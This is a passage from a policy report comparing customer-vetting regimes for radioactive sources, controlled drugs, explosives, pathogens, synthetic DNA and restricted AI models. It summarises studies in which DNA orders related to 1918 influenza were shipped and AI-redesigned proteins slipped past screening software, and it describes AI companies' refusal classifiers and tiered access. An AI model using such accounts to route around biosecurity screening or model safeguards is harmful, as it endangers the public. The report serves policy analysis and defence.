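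Much of the disagreement between the NRC and GAO is about which harms should count. The NRC considers deaths and injuries that radiation would cause soon after an attack, while GAO also counts evacuation deaths and economic damage. The NRC also criticizes GAO for considering the consequences of an attack but not its likelihood. GAO cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, where less than a category 3 quantity of radioactive material caused $156 million in cleanup and other costs. The accident is good evidence that a small source can do expensive damage, but it isn't evidence of how many people want to use one as a weapon.

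Licensing also cannot do much to stop a trusted employee from stealing material. In April 2019, police arrested a technician who had stolen three radioactive devices from his workplace in Arizona. According to a court filing, he intended to release the material at a nearby mall.

The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes loosening some rules for the more dangerous categories. It would end the requirement that employers repeat background checks every ten years, end weekly checks that category 2 material is still present, and require security refresher training every three years instead of annually. The changes would affect about 80,000 quantities of material that the NRC and 40 agreement states oversee.

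The NRC says no repeat check has led an employer to withdraw anyone's access since the requirement took effect in 2013. This is some evidence that the checks add little, but most employees would have had only one or two in that time. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave November 26, 2026, as the planned publication date for the final rule. The NRC is also proposing broader changes to materials licensing (Nuclear News, *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials*, 2026).

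### How other regimes compare

| Regime | Who must apply | Visit before approval | How a seller confirms permission | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radioactive sources, categories 1 and 2 | The organization | Yes, if unknown; also a security review | Must check with the regulator or its online system | Expiry, suspension or revocation |
| US radioactive sources, category 3 | The organization | Yes, if unknown | May accept a copy of the license | The same |
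| US controlled drugs | Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, prescribers and researchers | Sometimes | Can check the register | Expiry, closure, death, suspension or revocation |
| US explosives | Manufacturers, importers, dealers and users | Usually | Obtains a certified copy, or a coupon for limited permits | Expiry or revocation |
| EU explosives precursors | Members of the public, where a country allows licenses | The country decides | Inspects the license; asks professionals for business details | Expiry, suspension or revocation |
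| US high-risk chemical facilities, until July 2023 | Sites holding listed chemicals above set amounts | Usually, before approval of the security plan | No license to buy existed | Removal of the chemicals; the whole program lapsed |
| Canadian pathogens and toxins | Anyone working with covered agents, unless exempt | Depends on the risk | Must be satisfied that the recipient is licensed | Expiry, suspension or revocation |

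### Drug registrations that go out of date

Anyone who makes, distributes, prescribes or dispenses controlled drugs in the United States must generally register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). When a doctor applies, the DEA relies heavily on the state's decision to license them. Applicants must also answer questions about drug convictions and past disciplinary action. Doctors and pharmacies renew every three years, while manufacturers and distributors renew every year.

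For research with Schedule I drugs, the most restricted category, the DEA checks the purpose of the work as well as the applicant's status. Researchers generally have to submit a research protocol, and the health department considers their qualifications and the project's merit.

A distributor that doesn't know whether a customer is registered must make a good-faith inquiry with the DEA or the state. The distributor can look up a registration number online, so a forged certificate is less useful than it was in GAO's tests involving radioactive materials. Distributors must also report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones.

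However, a seller's check is reliable only if the register is accurate. In 2016 GAO identified 764 registrants who appeared to be ineligible because they had died, lacked the required state authority, or were in prison for drug-related felonies. They were a small share of more than a million registrants, and GAO's matching of records didn't show that any of them had misused drugs. But a distributor who checked one of their registration numbers could have been told it was valid. Even if every original application was sound, an official list needs regular updates from courts, licensing boards and death records.

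Valid registration doesn't prevent excessive orders either. During the American overdose crisis, large quantities of opioids passed through registered distributors, pharmacies and prescribers to people who used them illegally. The rules required distributors to report suspicious orders, but many reported too few or kept filling them.

### Explosives licenses check the workers too

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses companies that import, make or sell explosives, and gives permits to those that use them. Before the Safe Explosives Act of 2002, a person could buy explosives within their home state without a federal permit. The act required a permit for these purchases and extended background checks to employees.

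ATF checks two groups of people. "Responsible persons" have the power to direct a company's management and policies on explosives, and they must provide fingerprints and photographs. "Employee possessors" handle explosives or control access to them at work. The employer submits their identifying details, and ATF checks the workers against criminal and other records. The grounds for disqualification are similar to those in the FBI's security risk assessment for select agents. A worker who fails the check can appeal but can't handle explosives in the meantime.

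Checking both owners and employees matters because respectable owners can still employ someone who is barred, and checking only employees would miss the people who give them orders.

ATF usually inspects the applicant's storage before issuing a license or ordinary user permit, and must inspect again at least every three years. A seller gets a certified copy of the buyer's license or permit and a list of people allowed to accept deliveries.

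Occasional users of explosives can get a limited permit for up to six purchases a year within their own state. ATF issues them six coupons, and the seller takes one for each purchase. The coupons limit the number of purchases across all sellers, but not the size of each order. In GAO's tests involving radioactive materials, by contrast, nobody kept a shared count of category 3 orders, so each seller saw only its own.

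### The EU separates the public from professionals

Explosives precursors are chemicals that can be used to make explosives but also have ordinary uses in cleaning, farming and manufacturing. Licensing every buyer would affect a great many legitimate businesses. EU Regulation 2019/1148, which took effect in February 2021, therefore divides customers into members of the public and professional users.

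Members of the public can't buy restricted precursors above set concentrations, but a country may choose to license them to buy some of these chemicals at somewhat higher concentrations. The licensing authority considers the applicant's need, possible alternatives, storage arrangements and background, including any criminal record. A license can last up to three years, and the seller must check it and the buyer's identity document at each sale.

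Professional users don't need a license under the regulation. The seller instead asks for proof of identity, the customer's line of business, the company's name and address, and the intended use. It must then judge whether the purchase makes sense for that business. The seller needn't repeat the check within a year unless a new order differs significantly from earlier ones. It must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours and may refuse a sale.

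This is a know-your-customer duty for sellers, and only the occasional private buyer needs a license from the state. It lets ordinary trade continue, but it leaves much of the checking to sellers who want to make the sale. A plausible description of a business is weaker evidence than a visit to it, and a shell company could probably supply such a description. The duty to report suspicious requests can help the authorities connect those made to several sellers.

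### The chemical facility program that lapsed

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), introduced in 2007, regulated sites that held dangerous chemicals rather than individual purchases. A site with more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, assigned it to one of four tiers. High-risk sites had to maintain approved security plans, and there were about 3,200 of these sites when the program ended.

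These plans covered fences, alarms, deliveries and computer systems, as well as the people with access. The facility checked a worker's identity, criminal history and right to work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program for the department, compared names with the government's terrorist watchlist because employers can't search that list.

Congress had given the program only temporary authority. The House voted to extend it in July 2023, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority expired on July 28. CISA could no longer require security plans, inspect sites or screen workers against the watchlist. Before then, CISA had been receiving about 9,000 names a month to screen. Two years later Congress had still not restored the program, and CISA could offer facilities only voluntary help.

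Many companies presumably kept their fences and alarms after the lapse, since these were already in place and protected valuable property, but they could not replace the watchlist check. Any access system that relies on a government database could likewise lose its most important check while the private part continues.

CFATS also left a gap in the oversight of chemical sales. In 2007, Congress told the department to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can also be used in bombs. The department proposed rules in 2011 but never completed them.

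### Canada licenses by risk group

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a license for a much wider range of biological work than the American select agent rules do. The Public Health Agency of Canada has run the full system since December 2015. It sorts human pathogens into risk groups by the danger they pose to individuals and the public, and work with any pathogen above Risk Group 1 requires a license. Group 2 includes common causes of disease such as *Salmonella*, and Group 4, the highest, includes the Ebola virus.

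An applicant names a biological safety officer and describes the work. A research institution must also explain how it will oversee the risks. Containment requirements increase with the risk group, so a laboratory studying food poisoning needs fewer protections than one studying Ebola.

Individual security clearances apply to a smaller set, called security sensitive biological agents. Anyone who enters an area containing them needs a clearance or must be supervised by someone who has one. The checks use criminal, police and security intelligence records, and a clearance lasts up to five years.

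The Canadian law also covers pathogens that its schedules don't name but that meet the definition of a risk group, so laboratories must first classify an unfamiliar organism correctly. The government therefore has to license many more laboratories. It can manage this partly because it requires the expensive personal clearances in only a small part of the system.

### Why a visit and a verified license are both necessary

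GAO's three tests involving radioactive materials covered too few companies to show how often regulators or sellers fail, and GAO chose some of the states deliberately, including one with a history of weaknesses. Still, five sellers accepted a forged or altered license, and the one seller known to have called the regulator discovered the fraud.

The results for visits were more mixed. The prospect of a visit stopped the state application in 2007, and two of the three visits in the second test led to refusals. At the third, the building was empty, but the official still issued a license. A visit is useful only if the official checks that a real business with qualified staff operates there and refuses the license if it doesn't.

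Neither check can replace the other. Better visits would not have stopped the purchases in the third test, because the licenses were forged and no regulator ever received an application. Calls from sellers would have exposed the forgeries, but a call about the unaltered license from the second test would only have confirmed that it was genuine.

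## How do DNA suppliers check their customers?

Companies that make DNA to order usually can't check a customer's license. Their customers include university researchers, drug companies and start-ups, and most want genes that no law restricts, so no government office has approved the buyers. The supplier has to work out for itself who is ordering and whether the order makes sense, much as European sellers of explosives precursors do with professional buyers. Its advantage over those sellers is that every order specifies the exact DNA sequence, which software can compare with the genes of known pathogens before the company makes anything.

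Synthesizing nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) also makes it possible to bypass the controls on pathogens. The Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) points out that people no longer need to get a dangerous agent's genetic material from nature or from a laboratory that holds it.

Suppliers began checking orders before any government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Screening was still inconsistent in 2006, when a Guardian reporter ordered parts of the smallpox genome by mail (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). The US government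 issued guidance in 2010, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised it in 2023.

### How an order proceeds

The 2023 guidance describes what a careful supplier does, but it is voluntary. A November 2026 White House policy will replace the relevant parts of the guidance when the policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Suppose a university researcher orders a viral gene for work on a vaccine. The supplier first checks her identity by collecting her name, institution, and billing and delivery addresses, and comparing them with government lists of people and organizations that American companies may not trade with. Under the guidance, suppliers should find out about both the person who pays for the DNA and the person who will use it, since they may be different people. This is harder when the order comes through a reseller or a cloud laboratory buying DNA for a remote customer.

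The supplier then uses software to check the ordered sequence for stretches that match a sequence of concern. Under the 2024 federal framework, which built on the HHS guidance, the software examined stretches of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. Suppliers could use a commercial program, an open-source one or their own, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). An employee with biological training reviews any match, because many are false alarms. For example, dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. The framework let suppliers exempt sequences that met the definition of a sequence of concern but posed no known risk.

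If the order really does match a dangerous sequence, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. It asks the researcher what she plans to do and looks for evidence such as publications, a grant, or approval from her university's biosafety committee. Most orders never reach this stage, which keeps costs down and spares ordinary customers the paperwork. But the supplier only makes this check when its screening software flags an order, so if the software misses a dangerous sequence, the supplier will probably ship it knowing little more than the customer's name and address.

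A supplier that can't resolve its doubts should refuse the order and contact the FBI. It should also keep records for at least eight years, even if nothing seemed wrong at the time. The records could help investigators trace a shipment, and they might reveal a pattern that no single order showed.

Benchtop synthesizers make customer checks harder because they let a laboratory print its own DNA. The manufacturer knows who bought the machine but not necessarily which sequences people later make on it. Under the 2024 framework, manufacturers were supposed to verify the buyer and the buyer's institution, and to keep track of a machine that changed hands. Guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that they were also supposed to sell chemicals made solely for their machines only to legitimate customers. This applied even to customers nobody had checked when they first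 got the machine. Laboratories need fresh chemicals regularly, so these sales give the manufacturer more chances to check.

### Two tests

In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, ordered fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They placed the orders with the FBI's knowledge, on behalf of a biosecurity organization that does no laboratory work, and took simple steps to make the orders harder to recognize. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the DNA, including members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a shared screening protocol.

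The result is alarming, but it doesn't mean that 36 companies would have supplied a terrorist with a virus. No law required them to refuse the order, and turning the fragments into something infectious would take further skilled work. The customer was also a real organization with a plausible interest in the subject, so a supplier that noticed the sequences might have decided to ship them anyway. But the customer had no laboratory, and a legitimacy check should catch that kind of mismatch. GAO's undercover purchases of radioactive material revealed a similar weakness, but in far fewer sellers.

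The second test covered only screening software. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had used AI protein design tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. The team ran the corresponding genetic sequences through four screening programs. Some variants got past the software, and the programs differed widely in how many they caught.

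Screening companies had written and distributed fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. With the fixes, the programs caught on average about 97 percent of the variants that the team judged most likely to work like the original proteins. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. The 3 percent that got through may include few harmful ones, or none.

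The study suggests that screening needs continual maintenance, and is weaker evidence that AI has defeated it. Someone has to pay for the updates, and suppliers have to install them. The team restricted access to its most sensitive data, which researchers can get only by applying to an independent biosecurity organization. Developers use managed access for biological design tools for much the same reason.

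### From suppliers' promises to federal tests

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy released its screening framework in April 2024. As a condition of federal funding, life sciences researchers could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the part of HHS that prepares for health emergencies.

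The framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. A Brookhaven National Laboratory contract clause, for example, requires contractors to buy from companies that attest to following the framework, and a statement on a public website is enough. In *Sequence Screening*, the supplier Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron attests that it complies and promises to update the statement if that changes. The company may well comply, but a buyer can't tell from the statement.

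In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was 15 months late, and in the meantime the old framework's stricter standard was still set to begin on October 13, 2026. From that date, suppliers were supposed to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they didn't resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks beforehand, the government still had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

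The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), came out on November 5, 2026. The policy will require people and organizations with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from "Adherent Suppliers". HHS will keep a public list of them in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

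To get on the list, a supplier must verify its customers and send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes several further changes:

- NIST will write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. It will also test screeners and suppliers by imitating a hostile customer.
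- Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers will report any concerns that they can't resolve.
- A benchtop machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

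Compliance will also affect federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The penalties for institutions resemble those Feldman and colleagues proposed for AI tools.

The most important change is that the government will test the screening. In comments to *Science* relayed by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. A NIST test can show whether a program catches redesigned proteins, which a company's own statement cannot. Testing the customer checks will be harder, because NIST would have to see how employees respond to an applicant whose story is slightly inconsistent.

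The shorter threshold may give employees more false alarms to investigate unless the screening programs improve too, because shorter stretches of DNA are more likely to match something by coincidence.

NIST has to do much of this quickly because the policy phases in over 340 days. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Endy doubts that the money is certain. In October 2027, the deadlines could therefore still apply, but there could be too few people to do the testing. Executive policy is also easier to change than a statute, and NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years.

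### Private buyers and older machines

NSTM-6 applies to buyers who take federal research money, but not to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It encourages agencies to implement it in a way that extends screening to all orders but, as NTI notes, includes no means of making that happen.

The policy may reach some of these buyers indirectly. A supplier that serves both universities and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems, and Esvelt hopes companies will do this. But a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to join the list, and a person with harmful intentions doesn't need a federal grant to buy DNA.

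Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, is also concerned that the requirements for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, so the many machines already in laboratories can stay in use without meeting them. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but doesn't require it. She adds that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She thinks screening is necessary but only one of many protections, and that governments should also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

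These limits make it hard to predict how much safer the policy will make anyone, but Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has described what it would count as success. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. In the MIT test, only two of 38 suppliers, about 5 percent, did not ship. The tests wouldn't be identical, but the gap between 5 and 90 percent gives some idea of how much would have to change.

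### Why some suppliers want binding rules

Screening costs money, and a company that skips it can charge less. Screening is also a growing share of the cost of an order, because the price of making genes keeps falling while "the screening costs are kind of fixed", as Gronvall told KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri. Software handles most orders, but when a sequence is close to a match, a well-paid employee has to find out what it is, who ordered it, and whether they may have it.

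Customers have little reason to reward a supplier for screening. A researcher with an innocent order gets the same DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen, possibly sooner and with fewer questions. Stopping a dangerous order benefits the public, but the supplier pays for the screening and loses the sale. A voluntary system therefore puts its most responsible members at a disadvantage, and NSTM-6's preamble acknowledges that they have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

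If federal funding rules require universities to buy only from suppliers that screen, screening wins customers, which is why Gronvall supported such a requirement. But the requirement wouldn't help suppliers that screen compete for private customers; that would take a rule covering every supplier.

Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and some now want the law to require their competitors to do the same. In June 2026, leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record keeping. Nobel laureates, national security experts, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped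 organize the letter.

Some of these signatories have commercial interests in the outcome. Suppliers that already pay for screening would gain if their rivals had to pay for it too, and AI companies might prefer a strong check on DNA orders to stronger checks on their own users. A rule can be good for both the public and the companies that ask for it, but these interests are a reason to look carefully at who writes the details. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts industry support among the sources of the policy's political momentum, but its list of risks includes regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Large suppliers could, for example, favor requirements that small ones can't afford.

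### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

Two bipartisan bills would go further than NSTM-6. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced one of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), on January 29, 2026, with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of gaps in the government's existing powers.

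The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, which supports the bill, says the screening duty would apply to every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests to check compliance. Fleetwood, who opposes the bill, quotes penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations in *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*.

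| Scheme | Who has to comply | Who judges the screening | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 HHS guidance | Nobody; it is voluntary | The supplier | None |
| 2024 framework | Federally funded buyers | The supplier, by attestation | Tied to the buyer's funding |
| NSTM-6 | Federally funded buyers | NIST | Loss of funding; up to five years' ineligibility |
| S. 3741 | Suppliers selling to US customers | Auditors and testers | Fines |

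The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced seven months later, on August 31, and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce. Both bills thus rest on Congress's power over trade, which is why a statute could cover private buyers. NSTM-6 can't cover them because it relies on the government's power to attach conditions to its own money.

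NTI sees strengths in each bill and wants the sponsors to combine them. The combined bill would cover resellers and benchtop manufacturers as well as DNA suppliers, and give the Commerce Department one year to issue binding rules. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the text.

California has used its purchasing power much as the federal government has. AB 1963, part of the state's education code since 2022, concerns gene synthesis suppliers to the two public university systems. The University of California followed it with purchasing guidance and a sample attestation form in April 2023. Both appear in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

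Britain published voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers and their customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must agree to before it can become law.

DNA is easy to ship, so a customer turned away in one country may try a supplier in another. Hopkins argues that American rules could still have a wide effect without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen if they wanted to sell in the American market. This should work well for large exporters, but it would put no pressure on suppliers that sell only at home or to customers in countries with no rules.

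## How do AI companies decide who may use restricted models?

AI companies set their own rules for who may use their restricted models, much as DNA suppliers do. They verify the applicant's identity, ask about the employer and the work, and relax some of the model's safeguards for those they approve. They can often monitor what customers do after approval, which a DNA supplier can't. But they check applicants less thoroughly than the select agent program does, and they publish very little about their decisions.

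### One model with different safeguards

Ordinary accounts usually come with classifiers, programs that look for signs of dangerous use and can block requests. Verified accounts either have fewer of these blocks or give access to a separate model.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an example of the first arrangement. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is only for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. If a Fable user asks about life sciences research, the safeguards pass the question to a model from Anthropic's Opus family. They also pass on requests for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and for exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

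The accuracy of the classifiers affects how many people need to apply for verification. Anthropic reports that its biology safeguards now interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85 percent less often than when Fable 5 launched. If that is right, many students and patients no longer need to prove who they are. DNA suppliers similarly save effort by questioning customers closely only when software flags an order.

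A company can also let customers benefit from a restricted model without giving them direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) says the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and the customer can't ask it for an exploit. Similarly, hospital patients don't need a license for the radioactive source used in their treatment, because the hospital keeps control of it.

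### How OpenAI checks cybersecurity users

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and only organizations can apply for it.

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue goes through these steps, according to the help pages from OpenAI and a report on the program, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*:

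1. The applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, and be in a region where the program operates.
2. The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security and registers a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in.
3. Persona, an outside verification company, handles the identity check, which includes a government ID. OpenAI also uses know-your-customer checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device.
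4. OpenAI considers the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It then decides what access to give.
5. Once approved, the user has to switch Daybreak on before making a request, because it is off by default.

The security key holds a passkey, a sign-in credential that nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI first announced that individual members would need a key from September 1, 2026, but its troubleshooting page later listed October 1 as the deadline for existing members. The ID check connects a real person to the account once, and the key protects the account at each sign-in. The key makes a verified account much harder to steal, but it does not stop a verified user who intends harm. Members who no longer have a qualifying key can lose their approval and must then repeat the ID check.

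Organizations apply separately. An administrator submits the application, which describes the organization's security work and its ability to do it. After approval, the administrator chooses which employees get access.

As part of its application, the organization also accepts a contract with OpenAI that limits use to authorized defensive work by its own staff and makes it responsible for everything done with its approved accounts. If a breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim, the organization must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. This gives an established company a strong financial reason to supervise its staff, but it matters much less to a company with few assets.

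Government users have to accept extra terms that rule out offensive operations. They may use the program only for defensive work that supports an approved government mission or protected infrastructure.

OpenAI found a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, apologized, and invited the users to apply again. This shows that the company can quickly withdraw access from a group of users. OpenAI doesn't say in its notice how many accounts the issue affected or whether it let in people who should have failed the checks. A regulator would need these details to judge how serious the error was.

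### What approval allows on GPT-6 Astra

Passing the Daybreak identity check gives a user fewer refusals on only some models. Most Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, keeps its standard cyber safeguards for them. Fewer refusals on Astra are generally limited to organizations with Daybreak Red approval, where Blue users can get them too.

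The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is stricter and requires the user to have Red access personally. OpenAI's specialized GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. The organization must complete a security setup, which for API use includes listing the internet addresses its requests may come from. OpenAI says some safeguards remain even then.

An independent researcher with a clean record and a real need therefore can't normally get reduced safeguards on Astra, although OpenAI says a few individuals may have Red access as an exception. This resembles the select agent certificate, which approves a laboratory only for named agents and activities. But the list of select agents changes slowly, through published regulations, while OpenAI can change its rules with every new model. This lets OpenAI respond quickly to new capabilities, but users can't predict what their approval will cover a few months later.

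### How institutions get GPT-Rosalind

AI companies give access to restricted biology models mostly to institutions. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could use it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Organizations with a suitable business agreement can now apply, and laboratories at American universities have a separate academic plan. Approval of one laboratory doesn't cover the rest of the university, so a university email address isn't enough to get access.

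The application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, sets three conditions for institutions:

- The organization must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, such as developing medicines or improving public health.
- It must have good governance, including a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety.
- It must give access only to people with an approved need, remove that access promptly when the need ends, and protect its accounts from intruders.

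The applicant goes through a government ID check and provides basic business information. After OpenAI reviews the application, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorizes activation. Only the organization's authorized staff may use the model, and they can't build it into a product for customers.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research supports what OpenAI calls frontier biological work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Moving from Discovery to Research requires a further review.

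OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Discovery users get a less advanced model. It appears to be using the stricter monitoring to make up for less demanding entry checks. This is a sensible way to admit more people, as long as the monitoring can detect misuse spread over many ordinary-looking requests.

In its separate biology program for its general models, OpenAI asks customers to confirm that they have similar internal controls. Customers must also report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours and name someone to oversee access, a role similar to that of a Responsible Official at a select agent laboratory. But the FBI checks a Responsible Official's background and federal inspectors check the official's work, while OpenAI relies largely on what the customer declares.

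Rosalind Biodefense, launched in May 2026, funds access for developers of defensive tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites applications from universities, nonprofits, mission-driven companies and other qualified research teams around the world. Their projects might model epidemics, detect outbreaks earlier or improve screening. A related track serves selected US and allied government agencies with approved public health or biodefense missions. Early partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and evaluates possible medical countermeasures, and CEPI, which wants to develop vaccines faster.

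OpenAI is setting its own terms for early government access (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). The terms favor projects with a clear public benefit, which is a reasonable way to distribute a scarce resource. But a valuable project may still employ someone dangerous. If the Justice Department was right about who sent the anthrax letters, the sender worked at an Army vaccine laboratory.

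### How Anthropic and Google choose users

Anthropic first limited access to a small group of organizations and later opened applications more widely. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to organizations responsible for critical software so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. The project grew from about 50 organizations to roughly 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026).

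Google also starts with what an organization protects. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to advanced models to "high-priority defenders", such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the participants as trusted cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners, who first get Gemini models to help find and fix flaws.

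Anthropic's open application route is the Cyber Verification Program. It had one level of access until October 2026, when the company added Mythos models and divided the program into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives these terms:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
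| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage and several other uses. Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier and don't need new approval for current models.

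Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or business, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organizations must also state that they have certain security controls. From December 15, 2026, these controls include sign-in methods that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or code.

Red Team Access requires much better evidence of legitimacy. A testing firm can offer a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

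- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications; and
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A company's own testing team must provide evidence of its security program, name its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

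Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check with an independent source, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These requirements should make it harder for a newly invented company to qualify, like the shell companies in GAO's tests, which had websites but no history of real work. But Anthropic's published process doesn't include a visit, and an organization can claim to have controls that it doesn't use. Anthropic accepts independent security audits as one type of proof from in-house teams, but doesn't require them from everyone.

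Organizations are also mostly responsible for checking their own employees, just as employers judge whether workers can be trusted with radioactive materials. Organizations in the two higher tiers must state that they carry out background checks, and their administrators may add only members of the team named in the application.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organization that applies for Specialized Access. An applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access. A company that runs a power grid doesn't automatically qualify, because most of its security staff need only defensive tools.

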